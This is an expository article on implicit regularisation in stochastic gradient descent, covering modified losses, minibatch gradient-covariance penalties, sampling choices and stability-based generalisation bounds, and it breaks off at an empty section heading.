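# Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent and the distribution of training samples

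## How stochastic gradient descent works and how its training points are chosen

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to fit a neural network to data. It changes the network's parameters in many small steps, each computed from a few training examples instead of all of them. The idea goes back to a 1951 paper by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro on iterative methods that work from noisy signals. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), a review, ranks that paper with back propagation among the most notable developments in machine learning.

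A large network usually has more parameters than training examples, so many parameter settings fit the examples perfectly, but most of them would do badly on new data. The settings that SGD reaches tend to do well, even though the objective does not explicitly favour them. This tendency is called implicit regularisation. How strong it is, and whether it matters at all, depends on how the training points are chosen.

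### The update and the losses

Write w for the parameters and ℓ(w; x, y) for the loss on one example, an input x with its correct output y. In regression the loss is usually the squared difference between the prediction and y. The training loss is the average over the N examples at hand:

L_train(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Its gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of it. Each such step costs N gradient computations. SGD picks a small group S of B examples, the minibatch, and uses only those:

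w ← w − η · (1/B) Σ_{i in S} ∇ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here η is the learning rate, or step size. An epoch is one pass through all N examples, in which gradient descent takes one step and SGD takes N/B. The review illustrates how SGD saves computation with a training set that consists of ten copies of a smaller one. Gradient descent must compute ten times as many gradients per step as it would on the smaller set, while SGD computes the same number. Real datasets rarely contain exact copies, but many are redundant enough for SGD to save computation in the same way.

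A minibatch gradient equals the full-dataset gradient on average, but individual minibatch gradients differ from it, and the difference is called SGD noise. Suppose each example's loss is a parabola in a single parameter w, with lowest points spread evenly between −1 and 1. If w starts far to the left, every example pushes it right and the noise does little harm. Once w is among the lowest points, some examples push it left and others right, and progress slows sharply unless the learning rate shrinks. The spread among the examples' gradients, summarised by the gradient covariance, acts like an implicit penalty on the parameters.

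The goal of training is a small population loss, the average of ℓ over the whole distribution of interest. Researchers cannot compute this exactly, so they estimate it by the test error, the average loss on examples kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the population loss minus the training loss. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that this gap is zero on average for parameters fixed before anyone sees the data. This need not hold after training, because the parameters then depend on the same examples used to compute the training loss.

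### Explicit and implicit regularisation

Explicit regularisation deliberately restrains the fit, most simply by adding a term to the objective. Weight decay, the standard example, changes the objective to L_train(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The added term has gradient λw, so each step also multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, which shrinks them towards zero.

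Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much of a network's success comes from explicit regularisation by training networks with and without it. They trained an Inception image classifier with 1.6 million parameters on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, which has ten classes. Test accuracy was 89.05% with weight decay and randomly cropped images, and 85.75% with neither. The network fitted the training images perfectly both times. It also fitted them perfectly after every label had been replaced with a random one, although test accuracy then fell to 9.78%, which is chance. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, removing all explicit regularisation reduced accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%. These techniques therefore help, but 59.80% is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, so the conclusion that explicit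 regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" seems fair. The experiment alone doesn't show that SGD accounts for the accuracy that remains without explicit regularisation, since the architecture could also account for it.

*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) had already pointed to the optimiser. In its experiments, test error kept falling as networks grew past the size needed for zero training error, even with five percent of the labels randomised. The paper also treated data reuse as relevant to regularisation, listing one-pass training, in which the algorithm sees each example only once, among explicit regularisers such as weight decay and dropout (randomly silencing units during training). The experiments used none of the regularisers on that list.

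Zhao defines implicit regularisation as a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the algorithm, the starting point, the parameterisation and the training path, with no penalty in the objective. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate this preference by looking for a function R such that explicitly training on L_train + R gives the same result as the real procedure on L_train alone. If an update equals −η∇(L_train + R), its difference from −η∇L_train is −η∇R, which gives information about R. They show in a two-parameter model that minibatching produces such differences.

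A suitable R need not exist, though. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, reports that even for a single neuron with ReLU activation, no non-trivial function of the weights describes which solution gradient training finds. Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, study convex problems, where theory guarantees that after T examples SGD's population loss exceeds the best possible by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T. They construct a case in which a very large set of solutions share the same training loss and the same penalty, and SGD lands at an arbitrary point of that set. Members of the set are not in general guaranteed to generalise, yet SGD still does. The guarantee depends partly on SGD using each example only once, so that each step follows, on average, the gradient of the population loss.

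### Three choices about the training points

The phrase "the distribution of training samples" can refer to three different choices, and it is easy to run them together.

SGD can form minibatches from a fixed training set by picking examples at random with replacement, by shuffling the set and working through it (random reshuffling), or by following a fixed order. The batch size B can be anything from 1 to the number of training examples N. These choices don't change the training loss function, but they can change where training ends. For example, *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) analyses SignSGD, a variant that keeps only the sign of each gradient coordinate, on a classification problem in which every class has its own input coordinate. With one example per step and random reshuffling, the weights settle into the direction given by the average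 of the individual examples' sign patterns, so a class with twice as many examples gets twice the weight. A full-batch step would move every class's weights by the same amount, however many examples each class had.

SGD can either go through a fixed dataset several times or use fresh examples at every step. With fresh sampling there is no finite set to overfit, and SGD reduces the population loss directly. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* adds that the two settings are practically indistinguishable while the dataset size N is large compared with the number of steps so far. They begin to differ once examples repeat. In least-squares models, according to work reviewed in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026), reuse gives the dynamics a memory of earlier steps. Shuffling does not remove this memory.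 In a quadratic model in *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026), a single pass in a fixed order lowers test error before any example repeats. Reshuffling affects how later passes converge, but those passes still reuse old data. In deep networks, the difference in test error between training on reused examples and training on fresh ones is called the bootstrap error.

The remaining choice is the sampling density, the probability density over inputs from which the training points are drawn. It may differ from the test distribution. Practitioners can choose it freely when they train on the output of a simulator, but they have limited control over it when they train on photographs from the web.

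A finding about one of these choices often doesn't hold when another changes. One example is the dispute over whether SGD noise helps at all. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) contrasts work in which the noise draws training towards simpler subnetworks with the "golden path" hypothesis, which holds that when every batch is freshly sampled, gradient descent without noise reaches a population loss at least as low as SGD's. Both could be true in different settings. The sections below cover the three choices one at a time, starting with minibatches.

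### An example in two dimensions

A problem small enough to solve by hand shows how the choices differ. Suppose a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the true weights are (1, 0), so the correct output is x₁. The training set has one example, the input (1, 1) with label 1. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits it, so the solutions form a line.

These solutions have very different errors on new data. If the test inputs have independent standard normal coordinates, the expected squared error of w is its squared distance from the true weights (1, 0). This error is 0 for the true weights, 2 for (0, 1) and 8 for (3, −2), although all three have zero training loss.

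Gradient descent from (0, 0) keeps the two weights equal, because the gradient of (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1) times the input (1, 1). If both weights equal a, a step replaces a with a − 2η(2a − 1), which multiplies its distance from 1/2 by 1 − 4η. With η = 0.1, a takes the values 0, 0.2, 0.32, 0.392 and so on, converging to 1/2. The squared test error at (1/2, 1/2) is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

This is the smallest-norm solution, the point on the line closest to zero. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, give the argument for any linear model with more weights than examples. Every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero stay in the space those inputs span. Only one point in that space fits all the labels. Any other solution adds a component at right angles to the space, which by Pythagoras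 makes the weight vector longer. The argument also covers SGD, because *Direction Matters* (2020) notes that single-example gradients lie in the same space. If training starts elsewhere, it ends at the solution closest to the start. From (1/2, −1/2), for example, it would happen to reach the true weights, (1, 0).

Gradient descent from zero can be called regularisation because it behaves as if the loss included an infinitely weak penalty on the size of the weights. Adding a weight decay term (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss puts the minimum at a = 2/(4 + λ), which is 0.4 for λ = 1 and about 0.488 for λ = 0.1. As λ goes to zero, the minimum approaches 1/2, the solution that gradient descent reaches from zero. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) states the same limit for least squares in general.

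The bias depends on the algorithm and on how the weights are parametrised, and it may or may not suit the problem. It does not suit this one, because the true weight vector is longer than the one gradient descent finds. Zhao gives a variant with input (1, 2) and label 1. Ordinary gradient descent from zero ends at the weights (1/5, 2/5). If each weight is instead written as a square and the square roots are trained from a tiny positive start, the result is (0, 1/2), which fits just as well and has only one nonzero weight.

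If we add a second example to the original problem, the input (1, −1) with correct label 1, the weights must also satisfy w₁ − w₂ = 1. The only pair that meets both conditions is (1, 0), so any procedure that reaches zero training loss ends there, regardless of the starting point, the minibatch order or the smallest-norm bias.

Suppose instead that SGD gets an endless supply of fresh examples, but every input is c·(1, 1) for a random c, with correct label c. Each gradient is still a multiple of (1, 1), so the weights still move together and training still ends at (1/2, 1/2). The test error is 1/2 after a million examples, the same as with one. The loss on these inputs is zero, so the problem can't be detected during training. Two fixed examples did better than this unlimited stream, and two fresh inputs from the standard normal distribution would almost surely have been enough to determine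 the correct weights.

Drawing fresh samples therefore does not guarantee that they cover the domain. An algorithm's implicit bias determines the outcome only in directions about which the data provide no information, and more data from the same places does not change which directions those are.

Fresh sampling can also reduce the error caused by noisy labels. If each label has random noise of variance σ², the formulas of Hastie and colleagues give an expected test error of 1/2 + σ²/2 for the single example and σ² for the two fixed ones. The second example therefore helps only while σ² is below 1. Above 1, fitting its label exactly adds more error from noise than learning the new direction removes. The endless diagonal stream, with a slowly shrinking learning rate, averages the noise away and returns to an error of 1/2, so it beats the two fixed examples when σ² exceeds 1/2.

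Hastie and colleagues note that a very wide network whose weights barely move during training behaves approximately like a linear model, which is some reason to think the example carries over to deep networks. The smallest-norm explanation is incomplete even for linear models, however. Zhang and colleagues fitted a kernel model exactly to the MNIST handwritten digits and got a test error of 1.2%. A preprocessing step halved the error to 0.6%, while the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

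The linear model also leaves out any effect of minibatch size. Gunasekar and colleagues show that with squared loss and weights starting at zero, the end point does not depend on step size, momentum or minibatch size, provided training converges to a perfect fit. Yet Vardi cites experiments on real networks suggesting that larger steps and smaller batches may improve generalisation. One difference is that the loss of a linear model has the same curvature at every solution, as Zhang and colleagues observe. In a deep network the curvature varies between solutions, and the amount of noise in the minibatch gradients varies along the way to them.

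## The hidden penalty on gradients that differ from sample to sample

Step size and minibatch size don't affect where training ends for a linear model, but both can for a deep network. The usual explanation starts from the finite size of the training steps. With an infinitely small learning rate, gradient descent would follow a smooth downhill curve on the training loss, called gradient flow. Finite steps leave that curve and stay much closer to the gradient flow of a modified loss, which equals the training loss plus a penalty on large gradients. With minibatches, part of this penalty is on differences between the gradients of individual examples, and that part depends on the choice of training points.

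### One step compared with the continuous path

Gradient flow moves the weights at velocity dw/dt = −∇L(w). To compare it with one step of full-batch gradient descent, let it run for time η and expand its position in powers of η. The velocity changes along the way because the slope changes, at a rate set by the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of L. Differentiating −∇L(w) with respect to time gives −H dw/dt, which is H∇L. The two end points are therefore:

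flow after time η: w − η∇L + (η²/2) H∇L + terms in η³ and higher

one step: w − η∇L

The step uses the slope at its starting point throughout, so it lacks the η² term. Now add an unknown correction ηR to the loss, and choose R so that the flow ends where the step ends. The correction moves the flow by a further −η²∇R at this order, which has to cancel (η²/2)H∇L, so ∇R = ½H∇L. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L. R must then be ¼‖∇L‖², and the modified loss is

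L(w) + (η/4) ‖∇L(w)‖²

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, obtained this result with backward error analysis, a technique from the numerical solution of differential equations. They show that one gradient step differs from the flow on L by order η², but from the flow on the modified loss by only order η³. For example, on the parabola L = (a/2)w² with ηa = 0.1, a gradient step multiplies w by 0.9, while the flow on L multiplies it by about 0.9048 and the flow on the modified loss by about 0.9003.

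The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so every minimum of L is still a minimum of the modified loss, but the penalty affects the outcome by changing the path that training takes. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model that predicts y as abx from two weights, a and b. The weights that fit perfectly form a curve. Gradient flow never changes a² − b², whereas each finite step multiplies it by 1 − (ηrx)², where r is the current error. Larger stable steps therefore end nearer to a = b, the solution with the smallest norm.

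To recover this penalty's coefficient from observed steps, Rudoler and colleagues compare each step with the gradient flow over the same time, because their usual comparison, between the real update and −η∇L, always gives zero for full-batch gradient descent. Simulating the flow with many small gradient steps would not work, because small steps also deviate from the flow, though by less.

### From the full gradient to minibatches

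The same expansion applies to each SGD step separately. As *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) puts it, a step follows the loss on its own minibatch plus η/4 times the squared norm of that minibatch's gradient. Averaging over minibatches brings in the gradient covariance. Because SGD noise averages to zero, the squared norm of a minibatch gradient is on average ‖∇L‖² plus the average squared length of the noise. For B independent draws the latter is tr Σ/B. Here Σ is the gradient covariance, and its trace, tr Σ, is the average squared distance between one example's gradient and the mean gradient. The average one-step loss is

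L(w) + (η/4) ‖∇L(w)‖² + (η/(4B)) tr Σ(w)

This formula averages over single steps. Finding SGD's average position after many steps requires a separate calculation, because each minibatch's gradient is computed at weights that earlier minibatches have already changed. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) did this calculation for one shuffled pass over a fixed dataset in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*.

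Write m = N/B for the number of minibatches in the pass, and g_j and H_j for the gradient and Hessian of minibatch j at the starting weights. To first order in η, the pass moves the weights by −η times the sum of all the g_j, which is −ηm∇L in any order. A shuffled pass therefore contains no noise at all at this order. At second order the pass adds η²H_j g_k for every pair in which minibatch k comes before minibatch j, because the step on k changes the gradient that j then supplies. This does depend on the order. Averaged over all orders, each pair contributes half the time in either direction, so the sum becomes

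(η²/2) · (the sum of H_j g_k over all pairs with j ≠ k) = (η²/2) · (m²H∇L − the sum of H_j g_j)

The first part, (η²/2)m²H∇L, is exactly what gradient flow on L produces over a time mη. The second part is −(η²/2) times the sum of H_j g_j, which equals −(η²/4) times the gradient of the sum of ‖g_j‖². Over the time mη, this has the same effect as adding to L a penalty of η/4 times the average squared minibatch gradient norm. The penalty arises because no minibatch follows itself within a pass, so the original sum has no terms pairing a minibatch with itself.

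Smith and colleagues then average over the ways of splitting the dataset into minibatches and get

L(w) + (η/4) ‖∇L(w)‖² + ((N − B)/(N − 1)) · (η/(4B)) tr Σ(w)

The factor (N − B)/(N − 1) appears because a minibatch without repeated examples is less noisy than B independent draws. It falls to about one half when a minibatch holds half the dataset and to zero when it holds all of it.

For a learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 128 and a dataset of 50,000 examples, the coefficient of ‖∇L‖² is 0.025 and that of tr Σ is 0.1/512, or about 0.000195. The shuffling factor, 49,872/49,999, lowers the second coefficient by about 0.25%. If single-example gradients typically lie at a distance of 10 from their mean, tr Σ is 100 and the covariance term adds about 0.02 to the loss. At a distance of 1 it adds 0.0002. The covariance term exceeds the full-gradient term once tr Σ is more than about 128 times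 ‖∇L‖², which is when the noise in a minibatch gradient is larger than the gradient itself. The strength of the penalty then depends on η and B only through the ratio η/B. Consistent with this, Smith and colleagues found that different batch sizes gave similar test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at equal η/B, unless the batch was too large.

For fresh sampling the factor is 1, since a minibatch of new examples is B independent draws from the population. *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lan, Schäfer and Liu, 2025) gives the same factor for drawing from a fixed dataset with replacement. That factor is correct for the average one-step loss but not for the average path. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) points out that when minibatches are independent, H_j and g_k average separately, so the second-order term is on average the same as for gradient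 descent. The average path therefore has no covariance penalty, only the (η/4)‖∇L‖² term.

The two results are consistent because they compare SGD with different losses. Over one pass through N fresh examples, SGD averaged over the order of the examples follows gradient flow on the loss of those N examples plus the covariance penalty. When we also average over the draw of the examples, SGD follows gradient flow on the population loss without that penalty. Gradient flow on the loss of a finite sample departs, on average, from gradient flow on the population loss, and at this order of approximation the covariance penalty exactly cancels the departure.

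Independent draws still produce noise, which scatters individual runs around the average path. In Beneventano's small examples, SGD with and without replacement both head for the smallest-norm solution, but shuffled SGD gets there faster and oscillates less. Accuracy didn't differ in a full-sized image classifier. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without replacement and got 95.70% on held-out images each time.

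### Which distribution the covariance belongs to

Σ is the covariance of per-example gradients under the sampling distribution, so it depends on both that distribution and the network. Suppose a share p of the draws comes from a group of examples whose gradients all equal u, and the rest from a group whose gradients all equal v. Then tr Σ = p(1 − p)‖u − v‖². An even split gives 0.25‖u − v‖², and a 90–10 split gives 0.09‖u − v‖². Changing the sampling density therefore changes the penalty, and it also changes the average loss unless importance weights correct for it.

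*Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) studies a setting where both effects are hard to avoid. Graph neural networks learn from linked data points, and their minibatches are sampled pieces of the graph, so the examples in a minibatch are not independent. The paper finds a bias in the average sampled loss and, separately, a penalty that favours parameters whose updates stay stable from one sampled piece to another.

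The clearest contrast is between training on a fixed dataset and training on a fresh stream with noisy labels. For a model f trained on squared loss, the gradient on one example is 2(f(x) − y)∇f(x), where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If the model interpolates a fixed dataset, f(x) − y is zero on every example, however wrong the labels are, so every gradient is zero and so is tr Σ. The two-weight model trained on two examples in the previous section therefore has no gradient noise at its solution.

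With fresh examples whose labels have noise of variance σ², the errors never disappear, because each new label has its own noise. Even where f is the true function, tr Σ equals 4σ² times the average of ‖∇f(x)‖², which is 8σ² for the two-weight model with standard normal inputs. This average doesn't depend on the weights in a linear model, where ∇f is just x, but it does in a deep network, where two settings of the weights can compute the same function and yet differ in how strongly the output reacts to small weight changes. Label noise then makes gradient variability differ between equally good solutions, which is a starting point for the selection effects in later sections.

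Measurements of SGD at a constant learning rate show similar behaviour. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) describes the weights' long-run distribution by an effective temperature, which sets the trade-off between spread in the weights and low training loss. The temperature changed smoothly with the learning rate in underparameterised models, but dropped rapidly to zero at low learning rates in overparameterised ones. The paper attributes this difference to how stochastic gradients behave near global minima. It varied only the learning rate, not the batch size.

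Whether SGD and full-batch gradient descent tend towards the same minima also depends on whether the model can fit every training example. Smith and colleagues note that if it can, the training loss and SGD's modified loss have the same global minima. If it can't, a global minimum of the training loss may not even be a local minimum of the modified loss, because moving away from it may reduce the gradient noise.

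### Adding the penalty on purpose

If finite steps help because of a hidden penalty, then adding the same penalty explicitly should let small steps do as well. Barrett and Dherin tried a simple version, adding a multiple of the squared full gradient norm to the loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and test accuracy rose by more than 12 percentage points.

Smith and colleagues tested the minibatch formula more closely. They trained a Wide-ResNet image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with a batch size of 32, no momentum and a constant learning rate. On the ordinary loss, the best learning rate for test accuracy was 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016), sixteen times the best rate for training accuracy. They then fixed the learning rate at 2⁻⁹ (about 0.002) and added λ/4 times the average squared minibatch gradient norm to the loss. This improved test accuracy substantially, and the best λ was also 2⁻⁶, as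 the theory predicts. With this penalty, the best learning rate for both training and test accuracy was 2⁻⁸, so most of the benefit of large steps was gone.

The agreement was looser for a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The best λ was 2⁻² and the best learning rate was 2⁻⁵, a factor of eight apart, although λ = 2⁻⁴ did about as well as the best learning rate. Smith and colleagues also averaged the best five of seven runs and took each run's highest test accuracy, which inflates the reported accuracy for all the settings.

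In the same paper, Smith and colleagues tested the penalty against another explanation, in which SGD behaves like gradient flow with added random noise whose strength depends on η/B. They took n small steps of size α on each minibatch before moving to the next, so the noise depended on nα, the total step size per minibatch, while the hidden penalty depended only on α. If the noise explained SGD's test accuracy, n should have made little difference after a fixed number of epochs. But the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% for n = 1 to 88.8% for n = 16, because larger n was stable only at smaller α.

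Geiping and colleagues asked whether training without minibatch noise could match SGD. They trained ResNet-18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at every step and changed the procedure in stages.

| Training procedure | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 87.36% |
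| With gradient clipping (a cap on the gradient's length) | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| With the gradient penalty over blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 94.97% |
| With the learning rate doubled as well | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Longer training and clipping closed about nine tenths of the gap, so most of SGD's apparent advantage came from full-batch training being slow and unstable. The penalty and the larger learning rate together closed the rest. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty slightly reduced accuracy, to 93.75%. Adding the penalty to SGD gave 95.81%, a change within the spread between runs, which fits the idea that SGD already applies the penalty.

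These runs still used random crops and flips of the images. To remove that randomness too, Geiping and colleagues generated ten altered copies of each image in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, and SGD reached 95.20% on the same dataset. Without any altered copies, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its default settings and 90.07% after retuning.

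The result shows that good accuracy on this task doesn't require randomness, but it doesn't make the differences between examples irrelevant, because the penalty needs the gradient of each block of images separately, and smaller blocks worked better. The runs also don't reproduce the exact strength of SGD's own penalty. Geiping and colleagues set the coefficient to a quarter of the full-batch learning rate, which peaked at 0.8, while the learning rate in their SGD run peaked at 0.1.

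Simple noise did not work as well as minibatches. The full gradient gave 75.42% without noise. Adding random noise to it lowered this to 61.41%, and multiplying it by random factors raised it to 79.25%.

### How far the expansion can be trusted

The derivation for a shuffled pass drops terms beyond second order in mη, the learning rate times the number of steps per epoch. In the worked example above, with η = 0.1 and about 390 steps per epoch, mη is 39. In Smith and colleagues' experiment it was about 24 at the best learning rate and 3 at the smallest rate mentioned here. Beneventano lists common image-classification set-ups with values from 0.004 to 470. Smith and colleagues call dropping the higher-order terms an extreme assumption, and λ matches the learning rate on CIFAR-10 more closely than the expansion would lead one to expect.

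A large mη need not make the neglected terms large, because they also contain the curvature, and a network's loss is nearly flat in most directions. Beneventano drops the assumption that mη times the curvature is small and requires only that the weights move little within an epoch. The covariance penalty then keeps nearly its full strength in flat directions but mostly fades in sharply curved ones, where shuffled SGD behaves on average like SGD with independent draws. In general, this broader result no longer describes descent on any single modified loss.

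High curvature also makes the modified loss inaccurate, and more careful averaging can't fix this. On the parabola, a gradient step multiplies w by 1 − ηa. At ηa = 2 the weight alternates between w and −w, while the flow on the modified loss would shrink it to about 2% of its value in a single step's time. In full-batch training of neural networks, the largest curvature often rises to about 2/η and stays there, a regime called the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) found that below this threshold the modified loss tracks gradient descent better than the plain loss does. At the threshold neither tracks it, but the paper's own averaged equation, which leaves out the squared-gradient term, does.

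The same work found that an explicit gradient penalty also strengthens the separate, implicit pressure towards low curvature that arises at the edge of stability. A gain in accuracy in the explicit-penalty experiments therefore doesn't show how much penalising the squared gradient norm contributed by itself.

The formula describes an average over many shuffles, so a single run can depart from it. For shuffled passes, the spread between runs first appears at order η², the same order as the penalty, while for independent draws it appears at order η. Smith and colleagues describe how to remove the η² spread for shuffled passes by running each epoch's minibatches again in reverse order. A single run then follows the modified loss up to the neglected terms. The trace may not exist if a few examples have extremely large gradients.

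Recent work extends the analysis beyond plain SGD. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) defines an "entropic loss" whose gradient flow reproduces finite, noisy steps, including those of algorithms that use a different learning rate in each direction. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, analyse momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step. With decay rate β, momentum adds a penalty of ηβ/(2(1 − β)²) times ‖∇L‖² and another of ηβ/(2(1 − β)(1 + β)) times tr Σ/B. At the common value β = 0.9 the coefficients are 45η and about 2.4η, so momentum strengthens the penalty on the full gradient nineteen times as much as the penalty on differences between examples.

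For Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, the effect can change sign. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient, with memory β₁, and of its square, with memory β₂. Cattaneo and Shigida predict that with large batches a larger β₂ pushes training towards sharper regions of the loss, so β₂ should stay close to β₁. With small batches the gradient noise reverses the effect, and β₂ should be much closer to 1 than β₁. In their experiments, the effect had the predicted direction both in small language models that overfitted a reused dataset and in a larger model trained in a single pass.

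## Whether a penalty on gradient variability explains low test error

Adding the hidden penalty on purpose raised test accuracy, but that alone doesn't explain why penalising differences between gradients should help on new data. Lan and colleagues propose an explanation that borrows a statistical technique, the bootstrap. Their argument has four claims:

1. SGD favours weights at which the gradients of the training examples agree with one another.
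2. The disagreement among gradients within the training set estimates how much they would change if we drew a new training set.
3. If the gradients would change little, training on a new sample would end at nearly the same weights.
4. Weights that hardly depend on the sample have nearly the same loss on new data as on the training data.

SGD should then have a small generalisation gap, and therefore a low test error wherever its training loss is low. The modified loss in the previous section supports the claim that SGD favours agreement between gradients, within the limits described there.

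### Estimating sensitivity by resampling

Statisticians often want to know how much an estimate would vary across samples when they have only one. The bootstrap treats that sample as the whole population, draws new samples from it with replacement, and measures how much the estimate varies among them. For example, the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 have mean 5. One resample might be 2, 2, 6, 8, with mean 4.5, and another 4, 6, 8, 8, with mean 6.5. Over all possible resamples the mean has variance 1.25, so its standard error is about 1.1. The word "bootstrap" has a related meaning in the bootstrap error defined in the first section.

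A minibatch is also a random draw from the training set, and its gradient is the mean of its samples' gradients. The covariance of minibatch gradients, multiplied by the batch size B, therefore estimates the gradient covariance of the population. Lan and colleagues prove that the two, summed over the steps of training, agree in the limit of a large training set. SGD never computes this estimate, because it draws only one minibatch before each weight update. The claim is that the hidden penalty is proportional to the trace of this estimate.

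The proof keeps the number of steps fixed while N grows, so with a fixed batch size, training covers less than one pass over the data in the limit. The estimate can fail badly after many passes. Once a network interpolates its training set, even one with random labels, the gradient noise nearly vanishes, regardless of the gradients on new examples. Low gradient variability at the end of training therefore does not show that a solution is insensitive to the sample, and any useful signal has to come from earlier in training.

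### From insensitive weights to a small gap

An exact identity links sensitivity to the gap. If we replace one training example with a new one and retrain, the original model's loss on the new example is, on average, the population loss, because it was not trained on that example. The retrained model was, so its loss there is, on average, the training loss. The expected gap therefore equals the average amount by which training on an example lowers the loss on it. Zhao calls this quantity average stability.

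Uniform stability is a stronger, worst-case version. An algorithm has uniform stability ε if replacing any one example in any dataset changes its expected loss on any test point by at most ε. The expected gap is then at most ε as well. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, bound ε for SGD with one example per step, when each example's loss is convex and smooth. Let G be the greatest length a gradient can have and β the greatest curvature. If no learning rate exceeds 2/β, then after T steps

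ε ≤ (2G²/N) · (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T)

The proof runs SGD twice, with the same starting point and the same sequence of positions in the dataset, on two datasets that differ in one example. When the runs use an example the datasets share, the step cannot move them further apart, because a small enough gradient step on a convex function never increases the distance between two points. At each step, they use the example that differs with probability 1/N. Each run then moves by at most ηG, so together they add at most 2ηG to the distance. The expected distance at the end is at most 2G/N times the sum of the learning rates, and the loss changes by at most G per unit of distance.

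With N = 50,000, G = 1 and a constant learning rate of 0.01, the learning rates in one pass sum to 500, so the bound is 0.02 after one pass and 0.2 after ten. A constant learning rate η adds 2ηG² to the bound per pass regardless of N, so more data lowers the bound only if the learning rate shrinks as N grows. Zhao gives the example of a learning rate near 1/√N, which here is about 0.0045 and lowers the one-pass bound to about 0.009.

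The theorem covers repeated passes over a fixed dataset, whereas the classical guarantees for SGD needed a new example at every step. For non-convex losses, Hardt and colleagues need shrinking learning rates, because a step on a shared example can push the two runs apart. The chance that SGD meets the changed example within the first m steps is at most m/N, so it is unlikely to do so early, and the steps are usually small by the time the runs separate. This allows the number of steps to grow slightly faster than N.

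This theorem supports the link from insensitivity to a small gap, but its bound depends on the largest gradient, not on the spread among gradients. The same proof works for full-batch gradient descent, where the changed example has weight 1/N in every step and so moves the runs apart by at most 2ηG/N per step. With equal learning rates and numbers of steps, the two algorithms have the same bound.

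Uniform stability also cannot explain why a network does well on real labels. The same ε has to hold for every dataset, including one with random labels. The network of Zhang and colleagues fitted random labels perfectly and classified about 10% of new images correctly, so ε for the error rate must be about 0.9 under that training procedure. An explanation of its success on real labels has to use properties of the data, as the bootstrap argument tries to do.

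### The part of the gap that SGD can control

Lan and colleagues start from the exact identity and expand it. Let d be the difference between the final weights with and without the replacement. To second order, the change in loss on the replaced example is the gradient of that example times d, plus half of dᵀHd, where H is the Hessian. If the gradient part is negligible, the expected gap is approximately

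½ tr(HV)

Here V is the average of ddᵀ, which Lan and colleagues call the algorithmic variability. The gap is small if the solution barely moves when one example changes, or if it moves only in flat directions.

The formula ½ tr(HV) requires the gradient of each individual example to be negligible, but the stated assumption covers only the average gradient over the training set. Suppose SGD estimates a mean by making one pass over N numbers of variance σ², with loss ½(w − z)² on the number z and learning rate 1/t at step t. It ends at the sample mean, where the average gradient is zero. The expected gap between test and training loss is σ²/N, but the formula gives σ²/N², which is too small by a factor of N. The formula is reliable only when the model nearly interpolates the training data, and the variability must then be measured along the training path because it vanishes at the end.

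The next result from Lan and colleagues measures gradient variability along the training path. Two runs that differ in one example receive different gradients only when they use that example, which happens once per pass. They bound the effect of these differences by a sum with two parts. The first adds up the population gradient covariance at every step, multiplied by the squared learning rate and the number of passes. The second adds up how far the gradients of the examples actually used lie from the population gradient, with the same multipliers. Minibatch noise estimates the first part, and the hidden penalty reduces it. SGD neither estimates nor controls the second part.

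In the first pass, the two parts have roughly the same average size, because an example that SGD has not yet used is equivalent to a newly drawn one. Their average sizes can diverge once examples repeat, because the weights have by then adapted to those examples. The derivation also assumes small learning rates and treats each gradient difference as unchanged until the end of training, although curvature would shrink or amplify it.

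### How much one step widens the gap

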